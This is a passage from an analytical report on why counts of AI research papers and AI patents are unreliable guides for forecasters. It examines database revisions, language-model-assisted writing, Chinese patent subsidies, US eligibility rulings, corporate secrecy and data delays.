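Among papers with a known country, China's share did not change over the year and the American share rose slightly. China's share seems to drop by more than five percentage points only when papers with no known country are included in the total. The last two columns are a better guide, but using them means assuming that papers with missing records come from the same mix of countries as the rest. That assumption is wrong if OpenAlex misses affiliations more often in some countries' journals than in others.

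The figures by type of institution changed just as abruptly. Universities' share of AI papers fell from 84.9% to 68.1% in one year, while government's rose from 4.9% to 12.4% and industry's from 7.1% to 11.5%. In China, industry's share rose from 8% to 18%. Research institutions do not change that fast, so the more likely cause is again the affiliation data, particularly because these shares exclude papers whose affiliation is unknown.

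### The same year in successive editions

Stanford HAI's 2022 AI Index put the number of AI papers in 2021 at about 334,500, and its 2023 edition put it at 496,010. Between the two editions, CSET, which supplied the data, began using Chinese keywords to find papers in Chinese and had another year to collect late records. The 2024 edition reported 242,290 papers for 2022 and growth of 1.1%, which implies about 239,700 for 2021, less than half the 2023 edition's figure. Stanford HAI told readers that the numbers "differ slightly".

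| Edition | Latest total | Implied total for the year before | Journal papers | Conference papers | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 496,010 for 2021 | | 293,480 | 85,090 | 65,210 |
| 2024 | 242,290 for 2022 | 239,700 for 2021 | 232,670 | 41,170 | 5,070 |
| 2025 | 242,740 for 2023 | 202,800 for 2022 | About 101,500 | About 83,300 | |
| 2026 | 257,890 for 2024 | 242,600 for 2023 | 124,000 | 62,030 | 62,520 |

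(The types add up to more than the total in some years, because one paper can belong to several.)

CSET changed both its sources and its classification method before the 2024 AI Index. The report's appendix lists two new databases, OpenAlex and the Lens. Extra databases should raise the total, so something else must have lowered it, perhaps a stricter classifier or better removal of duplicates. Between the two editions, the 2021 count fell by about a quarter for journal papers and by 63% for conference papers. The preprint count fell from 65,210 for 2021 in the earlier edition to 5,070 for 2022 in the later one. AI researchers rely heavily on conferences and preprints, so the new series is missing much of the work most useful to a forecaster.

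It even reversed the trend in conference papers. The 2023 edition showed them declining since 2019, but the 2024 edition showed them rising by 39% in 2021.

The 2025 edition switched to OpenAlex and the CSO Classifier. Its total for 2023, 242,740, is almost the same as the previous edition's total for 2022, but only by coincidence. The older total includes Chinese-language papers and covers all fields, and nearly all the papers counted are from journals. The newer total covers only English-language computer science papers, and well under half are from journals. For 2022, the only year for which the two series can be compared, the new series is about 16% lower.

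Comparing the headline figures from each edition would suggest that the number of AI publications halved in 2022, stayed flat in 2023 and rose slightly in 2024. Within each edition, the growth rates for those years are 1.1%, 19.7% and 6.3%. These rates come from two different series, and the 1.1% is doubtful because CSET's revised data seem to have missed many conference papers and preprints.

Estimates of long-run growth are more robust. The number of AI papers grew about 2.5 times between 2010 and 2021 in the AI Index's 2023 edition and 2.7 times in its 2024 edition, even though the 2024 edition counts less than half as many papers. The formula for labelling errors predicts this similarity when a method misses a fairly constant share of papers. The 2025 and 2026 editions, which use the same source and classifier, also agree closely on the total for 2023. The AI Index can therefore support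 the claim that AI papers more than doubled in a decade, but a change of a few percent in one year could easily come from a new method or database.

Counts from other databases also differ for recent years. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the number of AI papers peaked around 2020, while in the AI Index it was still growing strongly in 2023. Zhou and colleagues used a different database and a broader label, and the latest years in their database may have been incomplete.

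Stanford HAI dates each paper by its most recent version, so the total for a past year can change even when the counting method stays the same. For example, a 2022 preprint that comes out in a journal in 2024 moves from the 2022 total to the 2024 total. This makes it harder to test whether papers came before an advance in AI, because the recorded date can be a year or two after other researchers first read the work.

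### More papers from the same research

Even if every AI paper were labelled correctly and counted, papers would still represent different amounts of research. Researchers can report a project in one paper or split it into three, depending on what employers reward and how much effort it takes to write a paper.

Language models have made papers much easier to write. Kusumegi and colleagues studied preprints from three repositories up to mid-2024 in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025). They used the wording of abstracts to detect when an author had started writing with a language model, then compared that author's output with that of similar authors who had not. On arXiv, adopters posted about a third more papers after they started. On bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science), the increase was over half.

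An effect of this size matters for a yearly count. Suppose 1,000 researchers write two papers a year each, and half of them start using a language model and become a third more productive. The total rises about 17%, from 2,000 papers to 2,333. If this happens over three years, it adds about 5% a year, equal to most of the growth Stanford HAI reported for 2024.

The study does not rule out that the extra papers contain extra research. Researchers also use language models to write code and analyse data, so some may be getting more done. Those who adopted the tools might also have published more anyway, and detecting language-model use from wording is imperfect. But Kusumegi and colleagues found a reason to doubt the quality of the additional papers. More complex writing went with a better chance of later publication in a journal or at a conference among manuscripts written without a language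 model, but with a worse chance among those written with one.

The gains were largest for authors at Asian institutions, many of whom are not native English speakers. The AI Index series covers only English-language papers, so when a language model helps a researcher in China write a paper in English that would otherwise have appeared in Chinese, the count rises even though no more research has been done.

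AI conferences are also growing very fast. Among the leading ones, NeurIPS received 12,343 main-track submissions in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025, while ICLR went from about 11,600 for its 2025 meeting to over 19,000 for 2026. Attendance at the 16 conferences that Stanford HAI tracks reached about 101,000 in 2025. Some of this is growth in research, since many more people now work on AI. But submission counts overstate that growth, because authors usually send a rejected paper to the next conference, which counts it again.

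The published series does not yet show this surge. By the AI Index's figures, conference papers fell by about a quarter between 2023 and 2024. Stanford HAI warns that OpenAlex can take time to link a preprint to the conference that accepted it, and this delay is a more likely explanation than a real fall. (The edition is also inconsistent about journals, with a share of 62.8% in the text and about 48% in the chart.)

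Paper mills are businesses that write fake or worthless papers and sell authorship of them. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, compared with about 15 years for scientific papers in general. The study covered all of science, and nobody knows how many AI papers come from mills. Mill papers could easily inflate a count based on keywords, since a mill can apply a standard neural network to a public dataset at very little cost.

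In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. It had been receiving large numbers of these, which generative AI had made quick to produce. The change creates a break in any series based on arXiv, because a fall in AI preprints after that date could simply mean that arXiv was rejecting more of them.

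### Companies that publish less

Universities and paper mills produce more papers, but the companies with the most advanced systems seem to be publishing less of their important work. Each year Stanford HAI identifies the 100 most-cited AI papers. The number written by industry alone was 17 for 2021 and 19 for 2022, then fell to 7 for 2023 and 6 for 2024. Stanford HAI's 2025 report attributed the fall to many company laboratories publishing less often or giving fewer details.

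Papers that companies wrote with universities, which Stanford HAI puts in a separate category, also fell, from 35 for 2022 to 25 for 2023. The two categories together went from 54 to 32, so the figures don't support the explanation that companies had switched to writing papers with universities.

Over the same period, companies contributed fewer of the most-cited papers, but their share of notable AI models rose from about 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024 and 91.6% in 2025. The research group Epoch AI selects these models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or historical importance. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 87 came from industry alone and one from academia alone.

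Companies also disclose less when they do publish. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, one of the most-cited AI papers of 2023, left out the model's size and how it was trained. Developers released 80 of the notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how much data they were trained on. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a score for openness, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, but Stanford HAI says companies have since become less transparent.

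A yearly total would hardly show any of this. Industry produced 7.1% of AI papers in 2023, by Stanford HAI's count. If companies had published half as many, the total would have been less than 4% lower, and ordinary growth in papers from other sources would have hidden the change. A detailed paper that others can build on also counts the same as a technical report that leaves out the method.

The fall from 19 papers to 6 is large, but the numbers are small and the list covers only four years. Academic papers about language models, such as surveys and tests, may have pushed some company papers out of the top 100 even if companies published as much as before. The missing details in company reports are stronger evidence that companies are disclosing less.

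### Counting citations

One way to adjust for the rapid growth in papers is to weight each by how often other researchers cite it. A paper that nobody cites adds nothing to the count, which removes much of the reward for splitting results across several papers and most of the effect of paper mills, unless their papers cite one another. Weighting also reduces the problem of missing records. In 2023, papers whose country was unknown made up 20.7% of the AI Index's papers but 7.5% of citations.

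Weighting makes a great difference to the comparison between China and the United States. These are the figures for 2023:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers | 23.2% | 9.2% |
| Share of citations | 22.6% | 13.0% |
| Papers in the top 100 | 34 | 50 |
| Notable AI models | 15 | 61 |

China has two and a half times as many papers as the United States, but only 1.7 times as many citations and about two-thirds as many papers in the top 100. The citation measures are closer to the figures for notable models, which suggests that they reflect leading AI research in a way the raw count does not. The citation measures and the model figures are not fully independent, though, because Epoch AI selects some models because they are highly cited.

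Citations take time to build up, but forecasters usually care most about the latest year. Stanford HAI warns that its top 100 may change as more citations arrive. So far the changes have been small. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the number of American papers for 2022 fell from 59 to 58, and the American and Chinese numbers for 2021 and 2023 stayed the same. However, the lists only include papers that are more than a year old, which helps keep the counts stable but leaves them out of date.

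A top 100 list also can't show growth in the field, because it always contains 100 papers. It can be used only to compare shares, and even those can be erratic, as when Australia went from 2 papers in 2023 to 14 in 2024. Total citations can grow, but partly because more papers are being published, with longer reference lists. Popular surveys, datasets and software also collect thousands of citations without necessarily advancing what AI can do.

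Cit

ations were clearly useful in one case. Industry's papers in the top 100 fell from 19 to 6, which revealed a change in company publishing that the total number of papers would have hidden. But citations cannot measure work that companies keep to themselves. A forecaster who took the fall as a sign that industry research was slowing would have been badly wrong, because in the same years companies came to build nine in ten of the notable models.

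## Why organisations file AI patents, and why some do not

A company that stops publishing its AI research may still patent it, or it may keep the work secret. Economists call the share of inventions that their makers choose to patent the propensity to patent. It matters for the second premise because a count of patent applications depends on three things:

applications = inventions × propensity to patent × applications per patented invention

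The number of AI patent applications depends on how many inventions companies make, what share they patent and how many applications they file for each, but only the first of these measures inventive activity. Suppose companies make 1,000 AI inventions in one year, patent 30% of them and file one application for each, which gives 300 applications. A few years later they make 1,100 inventions, patent 40% of them and file an average of 1.2 applications for each, which gives 528. Applications have risen by 76%, although inventions have risen by only 10%. If filing habits had not changed, applications would also have risen by 10%.

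### Motives for filing

Companies usually have several reasons to patent. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing. Of those that had applied for patents on products, 96% said they did so to prevent copying, 82% to block rivals from patenting related inventions, 59% to avoid lawsuits and 47% to strengthen their position in negotiations. The survey dates from 1994 and left out software companies, but AI companies can have the same motives.

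A company that wants to block rivals may patent variations of an invention that it never intends to sell, so a single advance can produce several patents. Companies also use patents in negotiations, which often end in cross-licensing, where two companies let each other use their patents. A company needs more patents for this when its rivals hold more, so everyone's count can rise without anyone inventing more. *Patent statistics* (Dang and Motohashi) describes research suggesting that this happened in China, where patenting by foreign companies pushed domestic ones to build larger portfolios. *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office* (Kesan and Wang, 2020) cites an argument by Schultz and Love that companies use patents as defensive weapons, which makes the patents less likely to reflect a wish to protect research spending.

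Patents can also impress investors. Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2022), in *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, cite evidence that small companies find it easier to raise money after receiving a patent, beyond what the value of the idea itself would explain. A start-up therefore has a reason to file, and to describe its product as AI when investors want AI. AI patent counts then partly follow investment in AI, which makes them less useful for predicting that investment.

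| Motive | Effect on the count | Steady or changing? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing copying | Leaves out inventions that secrecy protects better | Fairly steady within an industry, until the law changes |
| Blocking rivals | Raises it | Grows as a field becomes crowded |
| Cross-licensing and defence | Raises it | Grows with rivals' portfolios |
| Signalling to investors | Raises it | Rises and falls with enthusiasm for AI |
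| Meeting official targets | Raises it | Can change abruptly with policy |

### Subsidies in China

Official targets matter most in China, where the patent office (CNIPA) grants three types of patent. Invention patents go through a full examination, and *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) treats them as the closest equivalent of US utility patents. Utility models, despite the similar name, are a lesser right that covers the shape or structure of a product, and CNIPA long granted them without a full examination. Design patents cover appearance. Wininger (2026), in *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics*, gives the number of grants in all fields:

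| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention patents | 1,044,777 | 971,930 | −7.0% |
| Utility models | 2,009,657 | 1,461,369 | −27.3% |
| Design patents | 643,318 | 666,245 | +3.6% |
| All | 3,697,752 | 3,099,544 | −16.2% |

More than half of all Chinese patents granted in 2024 were utility models, so a total that includes them is a poor measure of examined inventions. The problem is smaller for AI than for most fields, because a utility model must concern a product's shape or structure. A method of training a neural network therefore cannot be one, although a robot gripper or a camera with an AI chip can. Fang and colleagues avoid the problem by using only invention patents.

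Invention patents have their own source of inflation. Local governments began paying for patents at the end of the 1990s, starting with places such as Shanghai in 1999, and by 2007 all but one of the 30 provinces studied had a programme. Dang and Motohashi distinguish three kinds of payment, which should have different effects:

- **Filing subsidies** lower the cost of applying, so they attract weak applications that the applicant later drops or the examiner refuses. The share of applications granted should fall.
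- **Examination subsidies** also attract weak applications, but they persuade some applicants to go on to examination who would otherwise have given up. The share granted could move either way.
- **Rewards for grants**, which ranged from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet, encourage inventors to seek patents that are easy to get but worth little.

Dang and Motohashi matched patent records to a government survey of large and medium-sized companies. Companies that spent more on research had more patents, so the counts did contain information about research spending. But subsidies had raised applications by about 23% at a typical company, and granted patents by about 26%. Since granted patents rose at least as much as applications, examiners apparently removed none of the inflation.

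Dang and Motohashi found that where governments paid rewards for granted patents, companies wrote narrower claims, which are easier to get past an examiner. They measured narrowness by counting the nouns in each claim, since every added part or condition narrows the protection. For example, a claim to "a camera" covers far more than a claim to a camera with a round lens on a steel bracket, which a competitor can avoid by using a square lens.

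Estimates of the effect vary widely. Dang and Motohashi report that a 2012 study by Li put the increase in the propensity to apply as high as 160%. Even an increase that large cannot explain most of China's growth. Domestic applications rose by about 30% a year from 1999 to 2009, or nearly 14-fold. At that rate, an extra 23% takes less than ten months, and an extra 160% takes less than four years.

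Researchers disagree more about how subsidies affect patent quality. *China's Patent Explosion and Its Quality Implications* links policies that promote patents to a fall in average quality by several measures. Lin, Wu and Wu (2021), in *Could government lead the way?*, studied Chinese provinces from 1995 to 2010 and found that subsidies raised both the number of patents and their quality, although both effects faded over time. Early subsidies may have helped good inventors who could not afford the fees, while later ones may have mostly attracted people who wanted the subsidy. All these studies found that subsidies raised the number of patents, but none looked at AI separately, and most of their data come from before the AI boom.

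### Ending the subsidies

The central government has since ordered local governments to stop subsidising patents. According to China IP Law Update, a January 2021 notice required them to end subsidies for filing and examination by 30 June 2021 and subsidies for granted patents by 2025. Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022) describes a second notice, which required them to cut the remaining aid by at least 25 percentage points a year. China IPR (2021) reports that three government bodies had already told universities in February 2020 to stop rewarding staff for patent applications and to phase out rewards for granted patents.

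The exact end date is less clear. China's State Council said in 2021 that the payments would end before 2025, but *China*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures, lists the ban as taking effect on 1 January 2026. Shenzhen proposed stopping its payments by the end of 2023. The notices record the central government's orders but don't show whether every city obeyed them.

CNIPA has also been acting against "irregular" applications, its term for filings that do not protect a real invention. It investigated 597,000 of them in 2024, about 10% of all filings, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025). Mondaq's *China to Abolish All Types of Patent Subsidy Before 2025* notes that CNIPA deducts such filings from its official application totals. The official total can therefore fall because CNIPA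 catches more irregular filings, even if applicants' behaviour has not changed.

After these changes, utility model grants fell by 25% in 2023, 4% in 2024 and 27% in 2025, and invention patent grants also fell in 2025. CNIPA gave no reason, but Wininger's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (National Law Review, 2026) suggests that the campaign against irregular filings and a new examination system for utility models may be responsible. The end of subsidies could also have contributed, and yearly totals alone do not show how much each of the three contributed.

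AI patents seem to have held up better. China's share of the world's AI patent grants rose through 2024 in Stanford HAI's figures, while local governments were supposed to be cutting their subsidies. This suggests that subsidies were not the main reason for the growth in AI patents. The evidence is not conclusive, because many patents granted in 2024 came from applications filed when the subsidies were larger.

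Some of the pressure to patent in China now comes from a newer target for "high-value" invention patents. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for 12 per 10,000 people, and Xinhua's *Chinese mainland reaches 5.32 mln invention patents, trademarks close to 50 mln* (2026) reports that the country reached 16. By the end of 2025, 43.1% of valid invention patents counted as high-value, according to CNIPA's *Chinese Mainland Reaches 2.29 mln High-Value Invention Patents in IP Quality Pursuit* (2026). A patent can qualify by earning money, by lasting more than ten years, or just by belonging to a "strategic emerging industry", and AI is part of one. Local officials who want to meet the target therefore have a reason to favour AI patents and to prefer that applicants describe their inventions as AI.

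### What investors think Chinese AI patents are worth

Fang and colleagues offer the best evidence that Chinese AI patents are more than a response to subsidies. They estimated each patent's value from how the owner's share price moved, relative to the market, in the days around the grant. AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in both China and the United States, and in all seven branches of AI they examined. In China the gap was largest for natural language processing, knowledge processing and vision. They argue that subsidies alone cannot easily explain this, since investors should not value a patent filed only to collect a subsidy.

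That is a fair argument against calling the patents worthless, but the count may still be inflated. The estimates compare AI patents with other patents in the same country, and subsidies may have inflated both. They also depend on share prices, so they leave out universities and unlisted companies, including many small ones. The method, which Kogan and colleagues developed in 2017, assumes that no patent has a negative value and multiplies the share-price response by the company's total market value. If the largest technology companies hold a disproportionate share of the AI patents, part of the premium reflects the owners' size.

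Fang and colleagues used citations to assess patents whose owners have no share price. Private Chinese companies were slightly more likely to cite patents from universities, research institutes and state-owned companies than patents from other private companies (0.53 against 0.47, on a scale where the two sum to 1). This suggests that public bodies produce some useful patents. But a few good patents could attract most of the citations, so the result is weak evidence of how useful a typical one is.

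A rise in AI's share of patents is harder to explain by subsidies than a rise in the number of AI patents. In Fang and colleagues' data, AI patents rose from 3% of Chinese invention patents in 2014 to about 20% in 2023. A general subsidy would have raised AI and other patents together and left the share unchanged. Only support aimed at AI, or a change in how applicants word their patents, could have raised the share without a real move towards AI.

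Subsidies also have too small an effect to explain China's lead over the United States. Fang and colleagues count 183,302 Chinese AI patents and 48,197 American ones for 2023. If subsidies inflated the Chinese figure by 26%, as Dang and Motohashi found for companies in an earlier period, the corrected number would be about 145,000, still three times the American one. A forecaster can therefore be confident that China has more AI patents, but not that it produces three or four times as much AI invention.

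### How US court rulings change what people file

In the United States, the main disturbance has come from the law on which inventions are eligible for a patent. Section 101 of the Patent Act allows patents on machines, processes, manufactured articles and materials, but the courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. Software is close to the border between the eligible and excluded categories. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test. As Kesan and Wang explain, a court first asks whether the claim involves an abstract idea. If it does, the claim is eligible only if it adds an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into something more. Carrying out a known idea on an ordinary computer does not count as an inventive concept.

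Van Pelt, in *U.S. Patent Office Report Shows Improving Post-Alice Patent Examination Outcomes*, reports that eligibility rejections in the affected technologies rose by 31% within 18 months of the Alice ruling. They fell by 25% in the year after January 2019, when the USPTO gave its examiners new guidance. The USPTO's *Adjusting to Alice* (2020) concludes that the guidance largely reversed the ruling's effects on examination.

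Crouch (2026), in *Sixteen Years of §101*, traced the same swings through several million rejections from 2010 to early 2026. For business methods, such as software for finance and online trade, 30% to 40% of rejections included an eligibility objection before Alice. The share then jumped to about 90%. It fell to about 50% after the 2019 guidance, although no higher court had changed the law that year, and then gradually rose to the high 50s. Crouch concludes that instructions and training influence examiners more than court decisions do, so a change of director at the USPTO can alter the trend in granted patents.

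Applicants also reacted to the Alice ruling. Managing IP's *US business method patent applications fall 52.4% after Alice* reports that these applications halved within about a year. Across all the affected technologies, Acikalin and colleagues estimate that the ruling led to at least 2,362 fewer patents a year. That is under 1% of US patents, but the losses were concentrated in software and a few other fields.

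Acikalin and colleagues also checked whether the companies were doing less research. They trained a language model on applications that examiners had rejected under Alice, and used it to score how exposed each company's existing patents were to the ruling. After the ruling, exposed companies of all sizes patented less. Large ones kept their research spending about the same, while small ones increased theirs, apparently to stay ahead of competitors who could now copy them. The small companies also mentioned non-disclosure agreements more often in their annual reports, a sign that they were relying more on secrecy. A forecaster who relied on patent counts would have concluded that these small companies were doing less research when they were doing more.

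Figures from an unsigned website, PatentWorld's *Legislation and jurisprudence shaping the patent system*, seem to contradict this. Between 2013 and 2024, patent grants rose by 29% in the fields most affected by Alice and by only 3% in the others. Both findings can be true, because software was growing so fast that its patents could rise despite the ruling, though by less than they would have without it. A break of this kind may therefore not be visible in a rising total.

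### Two AI rulings in 2025

Two decisions in 2025 dealt with machine learning directly. In one, *Recentive v. Fox*, the federal appeals court for patents on 18 April rejected four patents that applied machine learning to the scheduling of broadcasts and live events. Mintz's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a law firm's commentary, quotes the court's objection that the patents claimed only "the application of generic machine learning to new data environments". On 8 December the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the docket page *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025).

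*Ex parte Desjardins*, decided on 26 September, had the opposite outcome. According to USPTO's *Appeals Review Panel vacates PTAB new ground of rejection*, the application described a way to train a model on a series of tasks so that it kept what it had learned from earlier ones. The office's appeal board had found this ineligible for a patent, but a panel led by the new director, John Squires, overruled the board because the invention improved the model itself.

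The appeal board has since become more lenient. Borella and DeGroft (2026) found that it upheld 88.3% of examiners' eligibility rejections in the first three quarters of 2025 and 75.4% in the fourth quarter. In the division that handles computing, the fourth-quarter rate was 48.3%, compared with 75% to 86% in earlier years. But the board decided only 977 such appeals in 2025, far too few to affect a national total directly.

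Examiners' decisions matter much more, and the evidence on them is mixed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) reports that the USPTO has treated AI inventions more favourably than it had in years. Crouch found only a small dip in examiners' eligibility rejections by early 2026, but his overall figures cover all technologies, so they could hide a change specific to AI. The USPTO will not publish most applications filed after Desjardins until at least the spring of 2027.

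The two rulings may change the mix of AI patents more than their number. Recentive weakens patents on using AI in a new field, which might indicate deployment. Desjardins strengthens patents on better models, which are more closely related to capability. A forecaster could easily mistake a shift from the first kind to the second for a sign that companies had lost interest in applying AI.

The Supreme Court declined to hear two more patent eligibility cases on 16 November 2026 (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*), which leaves Alice in force. Congress could still override Alice. Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs* describes a Senate hearing on a bill that would make more inventions eligible.

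### Changing the words and the cost

Rulings also change how lawyers describe inventions. After Recentive, a patent lawyer quoted in Law360's *AI Patents Face Eligibility Hurdles After 1st Fed. Circ. Case* said that drafters needed to be "more clever" and "more strategic". The obvious strategy is to describe a change to the model, even when the invention is a new use for it.

This could raise an AI count without any change in what people invent. Under the USPTO's rules, a patent that uses a neural network without describing it does not receive a G06N code. If lawyers now describe the network at length to satisfy the courts, more of the same inventions will receive one. Classifiers that use the text of the claims may also score these patents higher. In the years after Alice, lawyers had the opposite incentive for some inventions, because anything that sounded like an abstract calculation risked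 rejection. Nobody has measured either effect well for AI patents, and the lawyer's remark is evidence only of an intention.

Language models are probably making patent applications easier to write, as they have research papers. This would raise the propensity to patent, and perhaps the number of applications per invention, since a model can write up ten variations almost as easily as one. The effect should be smaller than for papers, because patent applications carry fees and papers are often free to post. No reliable estimate of its size exists yet. Under China's rules, an application already counts as irregular if a computer generated most of its content at random, so officials there evidently consider machine-made filings a real problem.

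### Secrecy and open release

A company that patents an invention must publish how it works, and can enforce the patent only against copying it can detect. The owner of a hinge patent can take apart a rival's product to check for copying, but rivals train language models inside their own data centres, where they could use a patented method without the owner noticing. A company may therefore lose more by disclosing a training method than it gains from the patent.

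The survey by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh suggests that many industries have long made the same choice. On average, laboratories considered secrecy effective for about 51% of their new products, and patents effective for about 35%. For new processes, such as manufacturing methods, the figures were 51% and 23%. Training a model resembles a manufacturing process more than a product, so one would expect AI developers to prefer secrecy. Kesan and Wang note that inventors may also prefer to keep software as a trade secret when they cannot tell whether it is eligible for a patent.

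AI companies seem to differ greatly in their approach to patents. According to IFI CLAIMS, some hold large portfolios, some hold "a few defensive patents", and some rely more on trade secrets. It found few or no filings by several of the best-known developers of language models. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can hide its methods much more easily than one that sells a device. If the most capable systems increasingly come from companies that sell access, patent counts will miss a growing share of the most advanced work.

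Other developers publish their work without patenting it. Once somebody publishes a technique, nobody else can validly patent it later, so a company that only wants to stay free to use its own idea can post a paper or release the code. A company can also patent what it publishes if it files in time. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and Google also obtained a US patent on it. The same invention can therefore appear in both the patent count and the paper count, in only one of them, or in neither.

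Some companies patent their inventions but promise not to use the patents to attack others. OpenAI, for example, pledged in 2024 to use its patents only defensively, as long as others do not threaten it or its users. Pledged patents are counted in patent totals like any others. They may reflect real research, but they no longer indicate that the owner plans to keep competitors out of a market.

### Correcting the counts

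Analysts who know about these problems often adjust the counts before using them. Each adjustment removes one bias and usually introduces another.

| Correction | What it fixes | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Count grants only | Removes applications that examiners refuse or applicants abandon | Arrives later, and follows examiners' speed and policy |
| Count international families | Removes cheap filings made only at home | Favours large exporters and leaves out most AI patents |
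| Weight by citations | Gives more weight to influential patents | Takes years, and depends on how many later patents exist |
| Count renewed patents | Keeps only patents that owners still pay for | Says almost nothing about recent inventions |
| Measure the breadth of claims | Gives less weight to narrow patents, and works at once | Depends on drafting style and translation |

Counting only grants is the most common correction and, for China, perhaps the most misleading. Dang and Motohashi's results show that grant counts can be as inflated as application counts when governments reward grants. Grant counts also depend on how quickly the patent office works. Xinhua reports that CNIPA cut its processing time for invention patents to 15 months in 2025. Such a cut temporarily raises the number of grants even if invention does not increase.

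Counting only international families uses cost as a filter, since a company is unlikely to pay for patents in three countries just to collect a small reward at home. The filter is imperfect, partly because Chinese subsidies also covered foreign patents, as China IP Law Update notes. Dang and Motohashi add that Chinese companies that patent abroad tend to be larger, younger and more dependent on exports than those that file only at home. For generative AI, counting only international families also discards about nine filings in ten, including any good inventions whose owners sell only in their own country.

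Citations are the best-supported measure of a patent's value. Dang and Motohashi list studies in which highly cited patents were worth more by several measures, including the fees that owners paid to keep them and the owners' stock-market value. Dang and Motohashi counted nouns instead because the Chinese patent office did not record citations in the data they used. Fang and colleagues got their citation data from Google Patents.

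As with papers, the newest patents have had little time to collect citations, so analysts usually divide each patent's citations by the average for its year. If patents from 2015 average 20 citations and those from 2025 average 2, a 2015 patent with 40 and a 2025 patent with 4 both get a weight of 2. This makes comparisons within a year fair, but it also makes the average weight 1 in every year. If the average quality of AI patents halved over the decade, the weighted total would not show it. Citation weights are therefore much better for comparing countries or companies in the same year than for judging a trend.

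Owners must pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force, so each payment shows that the owner still thinks the patent is worth something. According to Dang and Motohashi, Zhang and Chen used renewals in 2012 to find that Chinese owners' patents were worth less than those held in China by foreign companies. But owners take years to decide which patents to drop, so by the time renewals show which AI patents from 2025 were valuable, forecasters will already have seen how the technology developed.

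None of these corrections can add an invention to the count if nobody filed a patent application for it. If a laboratory keeps its best training method secret and patents a minor improvement to its user interface, weighting can at most make the interface patent count for less.

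## Delays in the data, and forecasts of the counts themselves

Inventions that companies do patent still take years to appear in yearly counts. Suppose a company files a US patent application on a training method in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.

| Date | What happens | Counts that can now include it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The company files the application | None |
| September 2024 | The USPTO publishes it, 18 months later | Applications |
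| June 2025 | The USPTO grants the patent | Grants |
| April 2026 | A new AI Index comes out, with data up to 2024 | Still not in the AI Index |
| April 2027 | The next edition adds 2025, if the schedule holds | The AI Index |

The patent would first appear in the AI Index about four years after filing, though its grant date is invented and many applications take longer. Stanford HAI warns of "notable delays" in both its patent and its paper data. The patent could be counted in 2023, 2024 or 2025, depending on whether the data producer uses the filing, publication or grant date.

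Some US applications stay hidden for longer, because applicants can ask the office not to publish them. Roberge (2026), in *Patent and Trademark Indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026*, documents the patent data behind a set of official US science statistics. Only about 70% of US applications are published before a decision, and the others become public only if the office grants them. Roberge estimates that the exact number of applications for a given year remains unknown for at least seven or eight years, and so counts only grants. Preparing the data adds further delay. The April 2026 documentation takes its US figures from a copy of the patent database released in March 2025.

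Some gaps in the data remain even after a long wait. According to Roberge, Singapore and Malaysia have not fully shared their patent data with the European Patent Office since 2020, and the office's worldwide database has nothing from Indonesia. A count for Singapore or Malaysia could therefore fall because the country's patent office sent fewer records.

### Truncation and how to correct it

Delays distort counts most when an analyst counts by filing year, because the latest years are then incomplete and the series can show a false drop, called truncation. For example, if filings rise from 100 to 130, but the database has all of the first year and only 60% of the second, the count goes from 100 to 78, a fall of 22% instead of a rise of 30%.

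Delays also affect counts of papers. In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) list how many papers they had from Scopus, a large commercial database, after each update. In January 2016 they had 2.37 million papers from 2014 but only 1.69 million from 2015, an apparent fall of 29%. By May 2018, late additions had raised the 2015 figure by 45%, and the apparent fall had shrunk to less than 5%. These figures cover all of science, but an AI series drawn from Scopus in January 2016 would have had much the same problem.

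The simplest correction is to leave out the incomplete years. WIPO did this in its 2019 report on AI, treating 2016 as the last complete year, according to Hannover Messe's *AI patents leap forward worldwide*. This is safe, but it removes the recent years that forecasters most want to see.

Another option is to scale up the latest year's count. If 60% of filings are usually visible at this stage, dividing 78 by 0.6 gives the correct 130. But this assumes delays haven't changed. If the patent office has sped up and 70% are now visible, the database will show 91 filings, and dividing by the old 60% gives 152. The analyst would report growth of 52% instead of 30%.

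Comparing the first release of each year's count avoids having to know the visible share. If last year's database also showed 60% of its latest year's filings, it showed 60, and the rise from 60 to 78 gives the correct growth rate of 30%. This works only if the share was the same in both years and somebody kept the old release.

Analysts can also use AI's share of all patents, which truncation doesn't distort if it hides the same proportion of AI patents as of all patents. Suppose there are 1,000 patents in each year and AI's true share rises from 10% to 13%. If 60% of AI patents and 60% of all patents are visible in the second year, the measured share is 78 out of 600, or 13%, which is correct. If AI patents take longer to examine and only half of them are visible, the measured share is 65 out of 600, or 10.8%, and most of the growth disappears.

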